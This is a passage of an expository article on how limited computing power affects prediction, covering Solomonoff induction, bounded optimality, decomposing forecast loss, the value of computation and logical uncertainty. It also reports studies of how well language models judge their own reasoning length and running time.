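# Limited computing power and the accuracy of an agent's predictions

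## Where a limited predictor's error comes from

To forecast is to assign a probability to something one does not yet know. Weather services, card players, chess programs and language models all do this with limited time, memory and data, so their estimates are worse than they could be. Researchers in computer science, economics and philosophy study how much worse the estimates are and why. These questions are harder to answer when the forecast is about another agent that is also computing.

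The predictor is the agent that makes a forecast, and the target is the agent or process whose behaviour it forecasts. A predictor's computing budget is the number of steps, and where relevant the amount of memory, that it may use for one answer. An agent is bounded if its budget is finite and affects what it believes and does.

### The ideal predictor

Theorists usually measure real predictors against an ideal one without limits. The standard ideal is Bayesian. It begins with a prior, which gives each hypothesis about the target a probability before any data arrive. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then rescales the results to sum to one. Its forecast is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities.

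Suppose a target in a repeated game is equally likely to be one of two types. In each round, one type cooperates with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1; otherwise they defect. The first forecast of cooperation is 0.5. If the target then cooperates, the probability that it is the cooperative type rises to 0.9, and the next forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The ideal also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the predictor knows every consequence of what it knows. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives an example in which someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and truthfully tells an agent the product. A logically omniscient agent would then also know the two primes, although a real computer could take an impractically long time to find them.

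Bayes' rule leaves open which hypotheses to consider and what prior to give them. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a fully general answer, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, set out for non-specialists. Write all data as a string of bits. Take a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its program. The probability that its output begins with the string x is

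M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x, "minimal" meaning that a program with bits cut off the end no longer produces x. The forecast that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x). Every program that fits the data keeps some weight, but a program ten bits longer than another has only 1/1024 of its weight. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a long run of zeros. Two short lines of Python print zeros forever, while printing ten zeros and then ones takes a counter and a condition, so the first continuation gets the higher probability.

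Suppose a deterministic program K bits long generates the string. At each step, the predictor's shortfall is the probability it didn't assign to the bit that actually comes. By Rathmanner and Hutter's bound, these shortfalls add up to at most K × 0.693 over infinite time. For a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 693, so the shortfalls must eventually become close to zero.

Marcus Hutter based an agent, AIXI, on the same idea. AIXI weights every computable environment by its simplicity, considers possible future sequences of actions, observations and rewards, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

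### Why no physical agent can be one

No program computes M. Finding M(x) would require knowing which programs ever output x, and some programs run forever without anyone being able to tell that they will. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding up the weights of those that have produced x so far. This total rises towards M(x), but there is no way to tell how far it still has to go. Forecasts are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals, so further computing can move it either way. They are still "limit computable", meaning that the provisional answers eventually converge on the right one.

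Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that the standard AIXI agent is not even limit computable, partly because no procedure can reliably detect an exact tie between two actions. They also showed that a modified version that chooses nearly the best action is limit computable.

An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963, and that Neth retells, shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable string. For any such predictor, we can build a string bit by bit, writing 0 whenever the predictor puts the probability of a 1 at one half or more, and writing 1 otherwise. The string is computable because the predictor is. However long the string gets, the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, but a second machine that runs the predictor and inverts its guess gets every bit right.

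M depends on the choice of universal computer, and on an oddly designed one "zeros, then ones" could be the simpler pattern. Solomonoff's defenders reply that the different versions of M almost surely agree in the long run, and that computers can approximate M in practice. Neth argues that these replies cannot be used together, because different computable approximations miss different patterns and may disagree forever. This counts against Solomonoff induction as a recipe for real agents, but less against it as the "gold standard" that Solomonoff had in mind. Even that standard is imprecise, since it varies with the choice of machine over any finite stretch of data.

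A physical agent is also smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold a complete, accurate model of it. The true hypothesis is then not among those the agent considers, and many of the Bayesian guarantees no longer hold. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, treats this limitation as central.

Even a predictor that gives up universality may not have enough computing power to be exact. A Bayesian belief network, for example, is a much simpler model. It consists of a set of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with arrows showing which depend on which and a table of probabilities for each variable. Exact inference means computing the probabilities of some variables from the observed values of others. The obvious method sums over every combination of values. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations,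 and three hundred have about 2 × 10^90. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that the general problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. According to *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*, the worst-case time in practice grows exponentially with the size of the network, although some classes of network are easier. Nobody has proved, however, that NP-hard problems need exponential time.

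If the ideal is out of reach, agents need another standard. Herbert Simon, whose work the survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) reviews, argued that people with limited time and ability "satisfice", meaning that they search until an option meets a preset aspiration level, then stop. He called this bounded rationality. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) credited Simon with a good description of behaviour but found in it no general advice on how to design an agent, so they proposed bounded optimality. For a given machine and set of environments, the bounded-optimal program is the one that scores best on average in those environments, among all the programs the machine can run. Because whole programs are compared, not single actions, the score already reflects the time each program spends thinking. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find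 the best move, but it would take perhaps 10^50 times too long and lose on time. Among the programs that fit in a machine's eight megabytes, the one that does best under tournament rules is bounded-optimal for that machine, but nobody can identify it, which is a real limitation. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist, has objected that designing a provably bounded-optimal agent is typically an intractable problem itself, and that it is not obvious which set of problems the designer should expect the agent to face.

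### Facts not seen and facts not worked out

A predictor that is unsure how a coin has landed has to look at the coin to find out. A predictor may also be unsure whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even, an example from *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on how to assign probabilities to such claims. It can find out by calculating, without observing anything, because the definition of pi already fixes the answer. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty.

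Most forecasting errors come from both missing information and limited computation. A chess player can see the whole board and still be unsure who is winning. Similarly, a predictor may have a program's source code and input but no idea what it will output. *Embedded Agency* describes an extreme case, in which an agent is certain of a mathematical description of its entire universe but uncertain about most of what follows from it. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty because it assumes a logically omniscient reasoner, who would give the claim that a particular digit of pi is even a probability of either 0 or 1. Theories that allow probabilities in between need additional mathematical tools.

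### How to score a forecast

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.322 bits if the event occurs and 2.322 bits if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of one bit either way, and the loss is infinite if the predictor was certain of the wrong outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 then scores 0.04 or 0.64, and the maximum is 1. Statisticians call both rules proper because a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty for an event of probability p by forecasting p.

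A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. Suppose there is a long series of targets, half of each type from the game above. One forecaster cannot tell the types apart and says 0.5 every time. Another recognises each type and says 0.9 or 0.1. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first forecaster's predictions don't help anyone choose whom to trust. Unlike calibration, log loss and the Brier score distinguish the two. The first forecaster has an average log loss of 1 bit and a Brier score of 0.25, while the second has 0.469 bits and 0.09.

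### Three parts of the loss

Expected log loss has a further use, because it splits exactly into parts with different causes. Let Y be the target's action, X the data the predictor has, and Z the relevant facts hidden from it, such as the target's type. Let p(Y|X) be the ideal forecast from the data, given the true frequencies and unlimited computing, and q(Y|X) the forecast that the predictor actually makes. Adding and subtracting log p gives

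E[−log q(Y|X)] = E[−log p(Y|X)] + E[log (p(Y|X) / q(Y|X))].

The first term on the right is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the loss of the ideal forecast. The second is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The entropy divides again. If the predictor could also see Z, the ideal loss would fall to H(Y|X,Z), and the amount of the fall is by definition the mutual information I(Y;Z|X). So

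expected log loss = H(Y|X,Z) + I(Y;Z|X) + E[KL(p(Y|X) ‖ q(Y|X))].

A limited predictor's error comes from chance, missing information, and the gap between the ideal forecast and the one it makes. More computing power cannot reduce the first two if the data stay the same.

If the predictor forecasts 0.8 for the two-type target before the first round, its expected loss is 1.322 bits. Of this, 0.469 bits is the entropy of the 90–10 gamble that would remain even if the predictor knew the type. Without the type, the ideal forecast is 0.5, with an expected loss of 1 bit, so missing information adds 0.531 bits. Forecasting 0.8 instead of 0.5 adds the remaining 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.322 bits, so a predictor that forecast 0.5 without any computation would have done better. The Brier score for this forecast splits into the same three parts, which are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09.

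| Case | Forecast | Chance | Missing information | Gap | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, not yet tossed | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin, tossed and under a cup | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether an uncomputed digit of pi is even | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-type target, first round | 0.8 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.322 | 1.322 |
| Same target, after it has cooperated once | 0.82 | 0.469 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.680 |

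The first three rows have the same forecast and the same loss, but their remedies have nothing in common. The line between chance and missing information depends on what Z includes. If Z includes the exact force of the thumb and the air currents, much of the coin's "chance" becomes information that the predictor lacks. When the target is a deterministic program and the predictor has its code and input, the terms for chance and missing information are both zero, and the gap accounts for the whole loss.

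The gap can come from a bad prior as well as from too little computing. Even Solomonoff's predictor, which has infinite computing power, has a gap until it has learned the process it is predicting, though the bounds above limit the gap's total size over time. In the example, a predictor might forecast 0.8 because it wrongly believes that seven in eight targets are cooperative, and then calculates correctly: 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8. Another might have the right prior but no time to do the sum, so it simulates the target five times, sees four cooperations and reports the fraction. Running each predictor again on the same data with more computing power would distinguish them. The second predictor's forecast would drift towards 0.5 as it ran more simulations, while the first's would stay at 0.8 until it had observed some real targets play.

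## Approximate estimates and the decision when to stop thinking

When an exact answer would take too long to compute, a predictor can use an estimate instead. Random sampling and search to a limited depth are two common ways of getting one. Both give some answer after a little computation and usually a better one after more, so the predictor also has to decide when a better answer is no longer worth the time.

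### Sampling and limited search

Sampling avoids the long sum that exact inference in a belief network requires. To estimate the probability of a disease, the predictor goes through the variables, causes before effects, and picks a value for each at random, using the probabilities in the network's tables. The result is one imaginary patient. The predictor does this n times and reports the fraction of imaginary patients who have the disease.

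If the true probability is p, the fraction is right on average, and its typical distance from p, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 this is 0.22 after 5 samples, 0.05 after 100 and 0.005 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of variables. With three hundred variables instead of thirty, each sample takes about ten times as long, while the exact sum would grow by a factor of about 10^81.

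Sampling does badly with rare events. An event with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of never turning up in a thousand samples, and a predictor that then forecasts zero will have an infinite log loss if the event happens. A common fix is to treat all values of the event's probability as equally likely beforehand, which gives a forecast of (s + 1)/(n + 2) if the event occurs in s of n samples. If an agent cooperates in four of five simulations, the forecast is then 5/7, or about 0.71, instead of 0.8. Sampling also does badly when the evidence is rare. If only one simulated patient in a thousand has the same symptoms as the real one, the simplest sampling method discards the other 999.

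Limited search suits problems that require choosing a sequence of actions. A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on down to a set depth. It scores the positions at that depth with an evaluation function, a quick formula based on features such as the pieces left on the board. It then works backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Suppose move A allows two replies, scored 0.9 and 0.2, and move B allows two, scored 0.6 and 0.5. A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.5, so the program plays B, although the average score is 0.55 for both.

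A chess position typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 35. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) cites a speed of 200 million positions a second for Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. At that speed, three minutes is not quite enough to search every line seven moves deep, counting both players' moves, so programs skip lines that cannot affect the choice. The paper gives Kasparov's speed as about three positions a second, yet he played almost as well, which suggests that choosing the right positions to examine matters a great deal.

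A sampler can estimate its standard error from the samples, but a depth-limited search has no comparable estimate of its error. If the loss of a queen lies one move past the cut-off, the program will get the same wrong score every time it runs. Searching deeper usually helps, but no general formula gives the size of the improvement. Monte Carlo tree search, which many Go programs use, combines sampling with search by playing out random games from the positions in a growing search tree.

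### Anytime algorithms and the best number of samples

In 1988 Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy gave the name "anytime algorithm" to a procedure that a user can stop at any moment and that returns the best answer it has so far. Sampling is one example, and search is another if the program searches to depth one, then two, then three, and keeps the best move from the last depth it finished. Contract algorithms, by contrast, need their time limit in advance and may have no answer if someone stops them early. Running a contract algorithm repeatedly with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds avoids this problem. In the worst case, the interruption comes just before the 8-second run ends, when almost 15 seconds have passed and the best finished answer comes from the 4-second run. A single run with the time limit known in advance could have spent just under four times as long on its answer.

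Knowing when to stop requires a performance profile, which gives the expected quality of the answer as a function of computing time. A designer can measure one by running the algorithm on many practice problems. Mouaddib and Zilberstein, in *Knowledge-Based Anytime Computation*, point out that an anytime algorithm's flexibility is hard to use without a profile, and that earlier attempts to build such algorithms for knowledge-based systems had not produced answers that improved predictably with time. The problem is harder when a system contains several anytime algorithms, the main subject of Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996). For example, a robot that must divide ten seconds between recognising an obstacle and planning a way round it needs a profile for each task. It also needs to know how a mistake in recognition would affect the plan.

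For sampling, the profile is a formula. The expected squared error of the estimate after n samples is p(1 − p)/n. Suppose each sample costs c, in the same units as the squared error. The total expected loss is then

L(n) = p(1 − p)/n + cn.

Its derivative, −p(1 − p)/n² + c, is zero at n = √(p(1 − p)/c). At that point the loss from error and the cost of sampling are equal. For p = 0.5:

| Cost per sample | Best number of samples | Standard error | Total loss |
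|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.1 |

When each sample takes a hundred times as much computation, the best predictor draws a tenth as many samples, and its standard error is about three times as large. So an agent with limited computing power can make poor estimates even if it uses that power perfectly.

The formula for the best number of samples depends on p, which the predictor is trying to estimate. A cautious predictor can assume p = 0.5, the value that calls for the most samples, and the extra loss can be small. If p is really 0.9 and each sample adds 0.0001 to the loss, the best number is 30, with a loss of 0.006. Assuming p = 0.5 leads the predictor to take 50 samples, with a loss of 0.0068.

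### The value of computation

Most decisions about thinking have no such formula, but an agent can weigh the benefit of more thinking against the time and computing power it uses in the same way. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good with independently proposing in 1968 that a program could choose computations based on their expected improvement to its decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in the late 1980s and early 1990s and used it to control search in the board game Othello.

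The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from a further step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. Let μᵢ be the expected utility of option i, given everything computed so far. An agent that stops now takes the option with the highest μᵢ. For one more step at cost c, the value is

E[max μᵢ after the step] − max μᵢ now − c.

A further calculation has positive value only if it might change the agent's choice. Suppose a safe option has a utility of 0.6 and a risky one has an expected utility of 0.5. A calculation that will move the risky option's estimate to either 0.45 or 0.55 has no value, because the agent will take the safe option either way. A calculation that will move the estimate to either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, raises the agent's expected utility from 0.6 to 0.7, so it is worth doing if the time and computation it takes reduce utility by less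 than 0.1.

Hay and colleagues treat this as a decision problem about thinking, which they call a metalevel decision problem. Each state is the list of results from the agent's computations so far. In each state the agent can run another computation, which subtracts c from its payoff and adds a result to the list, or stop and receive max μᵢ. The best policy for this problem is the best way for the agent to choose computations and decide when to stop. They simplify by keeping c the same for every step, and one can add a deadline by including the time used in the state.

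One of their theorems says that the best policy performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by c, the amount each computation subtracts from the agent's result. The value of perfect information is how much the agent's expected result would rise if it learned the true utility of every option with no deduction. The bound holds because the best policy does at least as well as stopping at once, so its average deductions cannot exceed its average gain from thinking, which cannot exceed the value of perfect information. For example, suppose an agent has to guess whether an event will happen, scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and considers every probability p of the event equally likely. If it guesses without thinking, it is right half the time. If it knew p, it would be right 75% of the time on average. Perfect information about p is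 therefore worth 0.25, and if each sample subtracts 0.001 from the score, the best policy takes at most 250 samples on average.

That limit applies only to the average. In another of their examples, one option succeeds half the time, while the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes. If each simulation reduces the agent's utility by a suitable amount, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Whenever the two numbers are equal, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be equal again after two more simulations (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but direct calculation gives 4/9). The chance of needing more than 20 simulations is about one in 3,000. No fixed number is certain to be enough, so an agent that follows the best policy will occasionally lose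 more utility through simulation than the decision is worth.

### Looking one step ahead

Finding the best policy means considering every possible sequence of future computations. A much simpler rule is to continue only if the next step, taken as if it were the last, would be worth the computation it takes. Hay and colleagues state that whenever this one-step rule continues, the best policy continues too. If taking one step and then stopping beats stopping now, the best policy must also beat stopping now because it could do the same, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late.

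The one-step rule does stop too early in the guessing example. The first sample raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 0.667. Suppose it comes out "yes". If the second is also "yes", the agent keeps its guess, and if the second is "no", either guess is equally good. The second sample alone therefore doesn't improve the agent's average chance of being right, so an agent following the one-step rule stops after the first, however little effort another would take. But the agent could take a second sample and, only if it disagrees with the first, a third. This raises the average chance of being right to 0.7 and takes 1⅓ extra samples on average. It is worthwhile whenever the burden of taking each sample is equivalent to losing less than 0.025 in the chance of being right.

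The remedy is to compare stopping with the best continuation, however long that is. For an agent with a maximum number of steps, *Learning When to Think* (2026) shows how to work this out backwards. Let W_d be the value of stopping after d steps and F_d the best value the agent can still reach from there. At the last permitted step F equals W, and before that

F_d = max(W_d, F_{d+1} − c).

The agent should stop exactly when W_d is at least F_{d+1} − c. The one-step rule uses W_{d+1} instead of F_{d+1}. As Callaway and colleagues note, the two rules agree if each step improves the decision by less than the one before, as happens when estimating p. With c = 0.0001 and p = 0.5, the fiftieth sample reduces the expected squared error by 0.000102 and the fifty-first by 0.000098, which is less than c, so the one-step rule stops at 50, the optimal number of samples.

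An agent must also decide what to think about, and how much thought an option deserves depends on alternatives the agent isn't thinking about. Hay and colleagues give an example in which option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability, and C has a known value. The agent can find out exactly what A or B is worth, but each check reduces its total by 0.2. If C is worth 0, the agent should look into A, because B is already the favourite and even a bad result for B would leave it ahead of the others' expected values. If C is worth 1, the agent should look into B, because a bad result would now make it switch to C.

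UCT, a popular method for choosing which moves to simulate in Go, uses a rule designed for gamblers choosing between several slot machines, where every pull wins or loses money. But a simulated game takes the same computing time whether it ends in a win or a loss. Hay and colleagues argue that UCT therefore runs too few simulations of moves that seem bad, and it also has no rule for when to stop. They changed a Go program so that it used the estimated value of further simulations to choose which to run and when to stop, at least for the move it was about to make. On a 9×9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, their version won up to 64% of its games against the original.

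### When one sample is enough

In the guessing example, one sample raises the agent's accuracy from 50% to 67%, three raise it to 70%, and five to 71%. No number of samples can raise it above 75%. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) used these diminishing returns to defend people's habit of deciding on very little evidence. In experiments they review, people predicted quantities such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median prediction was close to the Bayesian ideal, but individual answers were scattered as if each person had drawn one or two samples from the ideal distribution. Some psychologists had concluded that such people were not doing Bayesian inference.

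Vul and colleagues asked how many samples an agent should draw per decision to gain the most per unit of time. Suppose the agent gains 1 for a right choice and loses 1 for a wrong one. Acting takes five seconds, and drawing a sample takes one. With one sample per decision, the agent gains an average of 0.333 every six seconds, or 0.056 per second. With three samples, it gains an average of 0.4 every eight seconds, or 0.050 per second. One sample is better because the agent can use the time saved to make more decisions. If acting takes twenty seconds, three samples are better. In their calculations, one sample was best whenever acting took less than about ten times as long as sampling. Rules that stop early once the samples agree used nearly the same number of samples on average.

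The result assumes that the agent can always move on to another decision of equal importance, that its samples come from the correct distribution, and that it only has to choose between two options. An agent that faces a single irreversible choice has no later decisions to save time for. One sample is often enough to pick the more likely of two outcomes, but an agent that has to state a probability to within about 0.05 needs around a hundred.

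### The regress objection

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. To do that efficiently, an agent apparently has to decide how long to spend on the decision, and so on without end. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that, for a general class of problems, finding the best way to reason is harder than the reasoning itself. An agent that tried to control its thinking perfectly could easily do worse than one that didn't control it at all, by using up its time before starting on the problem.

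Sezener answers that some control is still better than either extreme, and he compares it to training a neural network. Random changes to the network take almost no computation to choose but achieve little, and the best possible change at each step takes too long to compute. Engineers mostly take many slightly wrong steps that are quick to compute. The sampling example supports him because the total loss changes slowly near the best number of samples. If each sample adds 0.0001 to the loss, the best number is 50 and the total loss is 0.01. Taking half or twice as many samples raises the total only to 0.0125. An agent that gets its thinking time wrong by a factor of two therefore loses little, so it has no reason to use much computation to get it right.

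The one-step rule needs only one short calculation before each step. The agent doesn't consider whether that calculation is worthwhile, which prevents an infinite regress. The rule stops too early, but an agent can partly correct this by learning from practice. Callaway and colleagues noticed that the benefit of further thinking usually lies between the benefit of one more step and the value of perfect information. Their program estimates it as a weighted average of such quantities, minus a multiple of the penalty for computing, and learns the weights by trial and error. On a version of the guessing problem with at most 29 samples, the learned rule scored no more than 5.19% below the best possible policy. For sampling penalties at which the best policy took more than one sample, the learned rule scored 20.3% above the one-step rule on average.

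To learn the weights, the program tried 500 settings and ran 2,500 practice problems for each, or 1.25 million in all. That much computation is worthwhile if the agent later meets many similar problems, but not if the next problem is of a new kind. Das's objection to bounded optimality, that a designer cannot easily say which problems an agent will face, also applies here. Given the regress objection, an agent cannot control its thinking perfectly, but it can use rules that take little computation and work on familiar problems.

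Researchers now apply the same idea to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) defines the utility of stopping a model's reasoning at a given point as 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes). At a penalty of 0.00001 per token, another 20,000 tokens lower the utility by 0.2, so they are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. The method first learns to predict how the reasoning will turn out, ignoring the penalty, and then fits a stopping rule to those predictions.

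*OS-Pruner* (2026) argues that a stopping rule should depend on how much the answer is likely to improve, whereas many earlier methods stop the model once its confidence passes a fixed threshold. A model that is 60% confident should stop if it has nothing left to try, but continue if it is halfway through a calculation that will determine the answer. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent that explicitly chooses what to work on next outperformed agents without this step in every comparison at the main budgets, on four benchmarks with three models.

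Models do not seem to be good at deciding when to stop. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming tasks and compared the 230 tasks that every model solved with the 100 that every model failed. The failed tasks took more tokens, with GPT-5 using less than half a million extra per task and Kimi-K2 about two million. Harder tasks naturally take more tokens, but Bai and colleagues think it likely that the models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests another possible explanation. If a model favours features of long answers for their own sake, continuing still has value by its own standard after the answer has stopped improving. The paper proposes an experiment with randomly assigned reasoning budgets to measure what the extra reasoning gains. Models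 also seem to respond only weakly to the number of points at stake when they divide a token budget between questions, according to a finding by Fan and colleagues cited in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026).

### A price on information instead of steps

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun avoid the regress in a different way, by leaving the steps of thinking out of the theory. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013), they start with a default policy q₀, which gives the probability of each action if the agent does not deliberate. Deliberation changes this to a new policy q, and the agent pays for the difference. It chooses q to maximize

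Σ q(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ q(a) log(q(a)/q₀(a)),

where U(a) is the utility of action a. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, the same quantity that measured the gap between an ideal forecast and an actual one. The number β sets the price. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to q₀(a) × e^(βU(a)).

Suppose two actions have utilities of 1 and 0 and the default policy picks each half the time. With β = 0 the agent follows the default. With β = 1 it picks the better action 73% of the time, a change of 0.16 bits from the default, and with β = 3 it does so 95% of the time, a change of 0.72 bits. As β grows, its choice approaches certainty and the change approaches one bit. The theory predicts that as β falls, the agent moves gradually from perfect choice to habit, and that it makes a mistake less often when it would lose more utility. The agent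 also makes no separate decision about how long to think, which avoids a regress.

The theory leaves out the work of finding the answer. If an agent starts at 50–50 on whether a digit of pi is even, the penalty for becoming certain is at most one bit, whether the digit is the tenth or the trillionth, although the trillionth takes vastly more computing. The penalty depends on how far the policy moved, not on how many steps the agent needed to find out where to move it. The two are sometimes related. If one option in a thousand is good and the agent finds it by drawing options at random and testing them, a certain choice carries a penalty of about ten bits and takes about a thousand draws. In general, though, there is no fixed ratio between bits and steps, and the theory does not explain where the default policy or β comes from. It is better suited to describing how far a limited agent's behaviour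 falls short than to determining when an agent should stop thinking.

### How well language models estimate their own running time

To decide whether more thinking is worth the time, an agent has to know roughly how long it will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four language models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's were 3.6 times. Two smaller open models underestimated, typically giving 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration. The correlation between estimated and actual times was 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o, and was not significant for the open models.

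The models did no better at predicting which of two tasks would take longer, at least on pairs that Garikaparthi chose to be difficult. GPT-5 was right on only two of the eleven pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner. This suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty, although eleven pairs is a small sample and the durations could differ by less than a second. The models also could not accurately estimate afterwards how long they had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for multi-step tasks that had taken 10 minutes.

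Much of this error probably comes from missing information. Garikaparthi notes that the same 200 tokens might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, and the model can't learn from the prompt which it is running on. It would need a clock, since more reasoning would not help. *AgentTime* (2026) tests whether agents can work for as long as a user asks, and in that test the transcript of the agent's run does contain the information needed to judge elapsed time.

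Results on forecasting other programs' running times support the same conclusion. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) described computing jobs to three language models and asked how long each job would take. On 16 text-generation jobs, the average error of the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 4.5 times that of a random forest, a standard statistical method, trained on 32 measured jobs. Five measured examples substantially reduced Claude's error, but not in every case, and on one type of training job they increased its average error.

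Predicting tokens instead of seconds removes the dependence on hardware, but models still do it poorly. Bai and colleagues let each of eight models inspect a programming task and forecast how many tokens it would use. The correlation with actual use was never above 0.39, and every model's forecasts were too low, whereas GPT-5 had overestimated seconds. This is plausibly because GPT-5 based its estimates on how long the work takes humans, while the token forecasts didn't account for how often an agent rereads its own history, since the whole conversation goes back into the model at every round. Some of the error is unavoidable, because token use varies even when a task is repeated. Among four runs on the same task, the highest count was about twice the lowest.

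Forecasting also used tokens, so the regress arises in practice. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task itself, yet their forecasts were not the best. GPT-5.2 did moderately well with a forecast that used less than 6% as many tokens as the task.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small statistical model could predict agents' token use better than the agents themselves. The model was trained on records of earlier runs, so its forecasts take almost no computation. When agents gave ranges that should have contained their total token use 90% of the time, the ranges did so only 52.7% of the time. The trained model's ranges did so 82.0% of the time, which is still overconfident. Before a task began, the model's single best guesses were no more accurate on average than those of the best competing method. Its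 advantage came during the task, when it could revise its forecast after each step. For GPT-5.4 on one set of programming tasks, the model's average error fell from 144,000 tokens at the start to 80,000 during the run, while the error of the agent's own forecasts fell from 152,000 to 126,000. Both errors would fall somewhat in any case, because less of the task remains to predict.

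## Probabilities for answers that have not been computed

A predictor can estimate the probability of a disease by sampling because a belief network gives it a distribution to draw from. The 87,653rd decimal digit of pi has no such distribution, since running the calculation a thousand times would give the same digit each time. Someone who hasn't run the calculation may still have to bet on the answer. Giving each of the ten possible values a probability of 1/10 seems reasonable, but standard probability theory does not allow it.

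### Why the usual rules forbid 1/10

Let φ be the claim that the digit is a 7. One law of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If φ is true, it follows from the definition of pi, so any statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same reasoning gives it a probability of 0. This doesn't help an agent who hasn't done the calculation choose between the two probabilities. *Logical Induction* traces recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

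The usual defence of the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It holds that an agent that breaks the laws will accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the agent considers fair one by one but that together are certain to lose it money. In mathematics, however, any ignorance leaves an agent open to a Dutch book. Suppose an agent has not computed a digit and offers a share in each of the ten possible values for 10 cents, where the correct share pays a dollar. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys the winning share and gains 90 cents. The agent's loss was certain because the digit could not have been anything else. An agent would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every Dutch book.

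In 1967 Ian Hacking discussed weaker versions of both the Dutch book argument and the law about implication. Under the weaker law, an agent can ignore the implication until it has proved that A implies B. This permits a probability of 1/10 for each value of the digit, but it also permits 0.99 for 7 and almost nothing for the rest. As *Logical Induction* objects, the weaker law doesn't determine what the probabilities should be before the agent finds a proof. In the same year, Leonard Savage further required that an agent with no other relevant knowledge give a claim a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true, which is about 1/10 for each possible value of a distant digit of pi.

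### Consistency that comes too late

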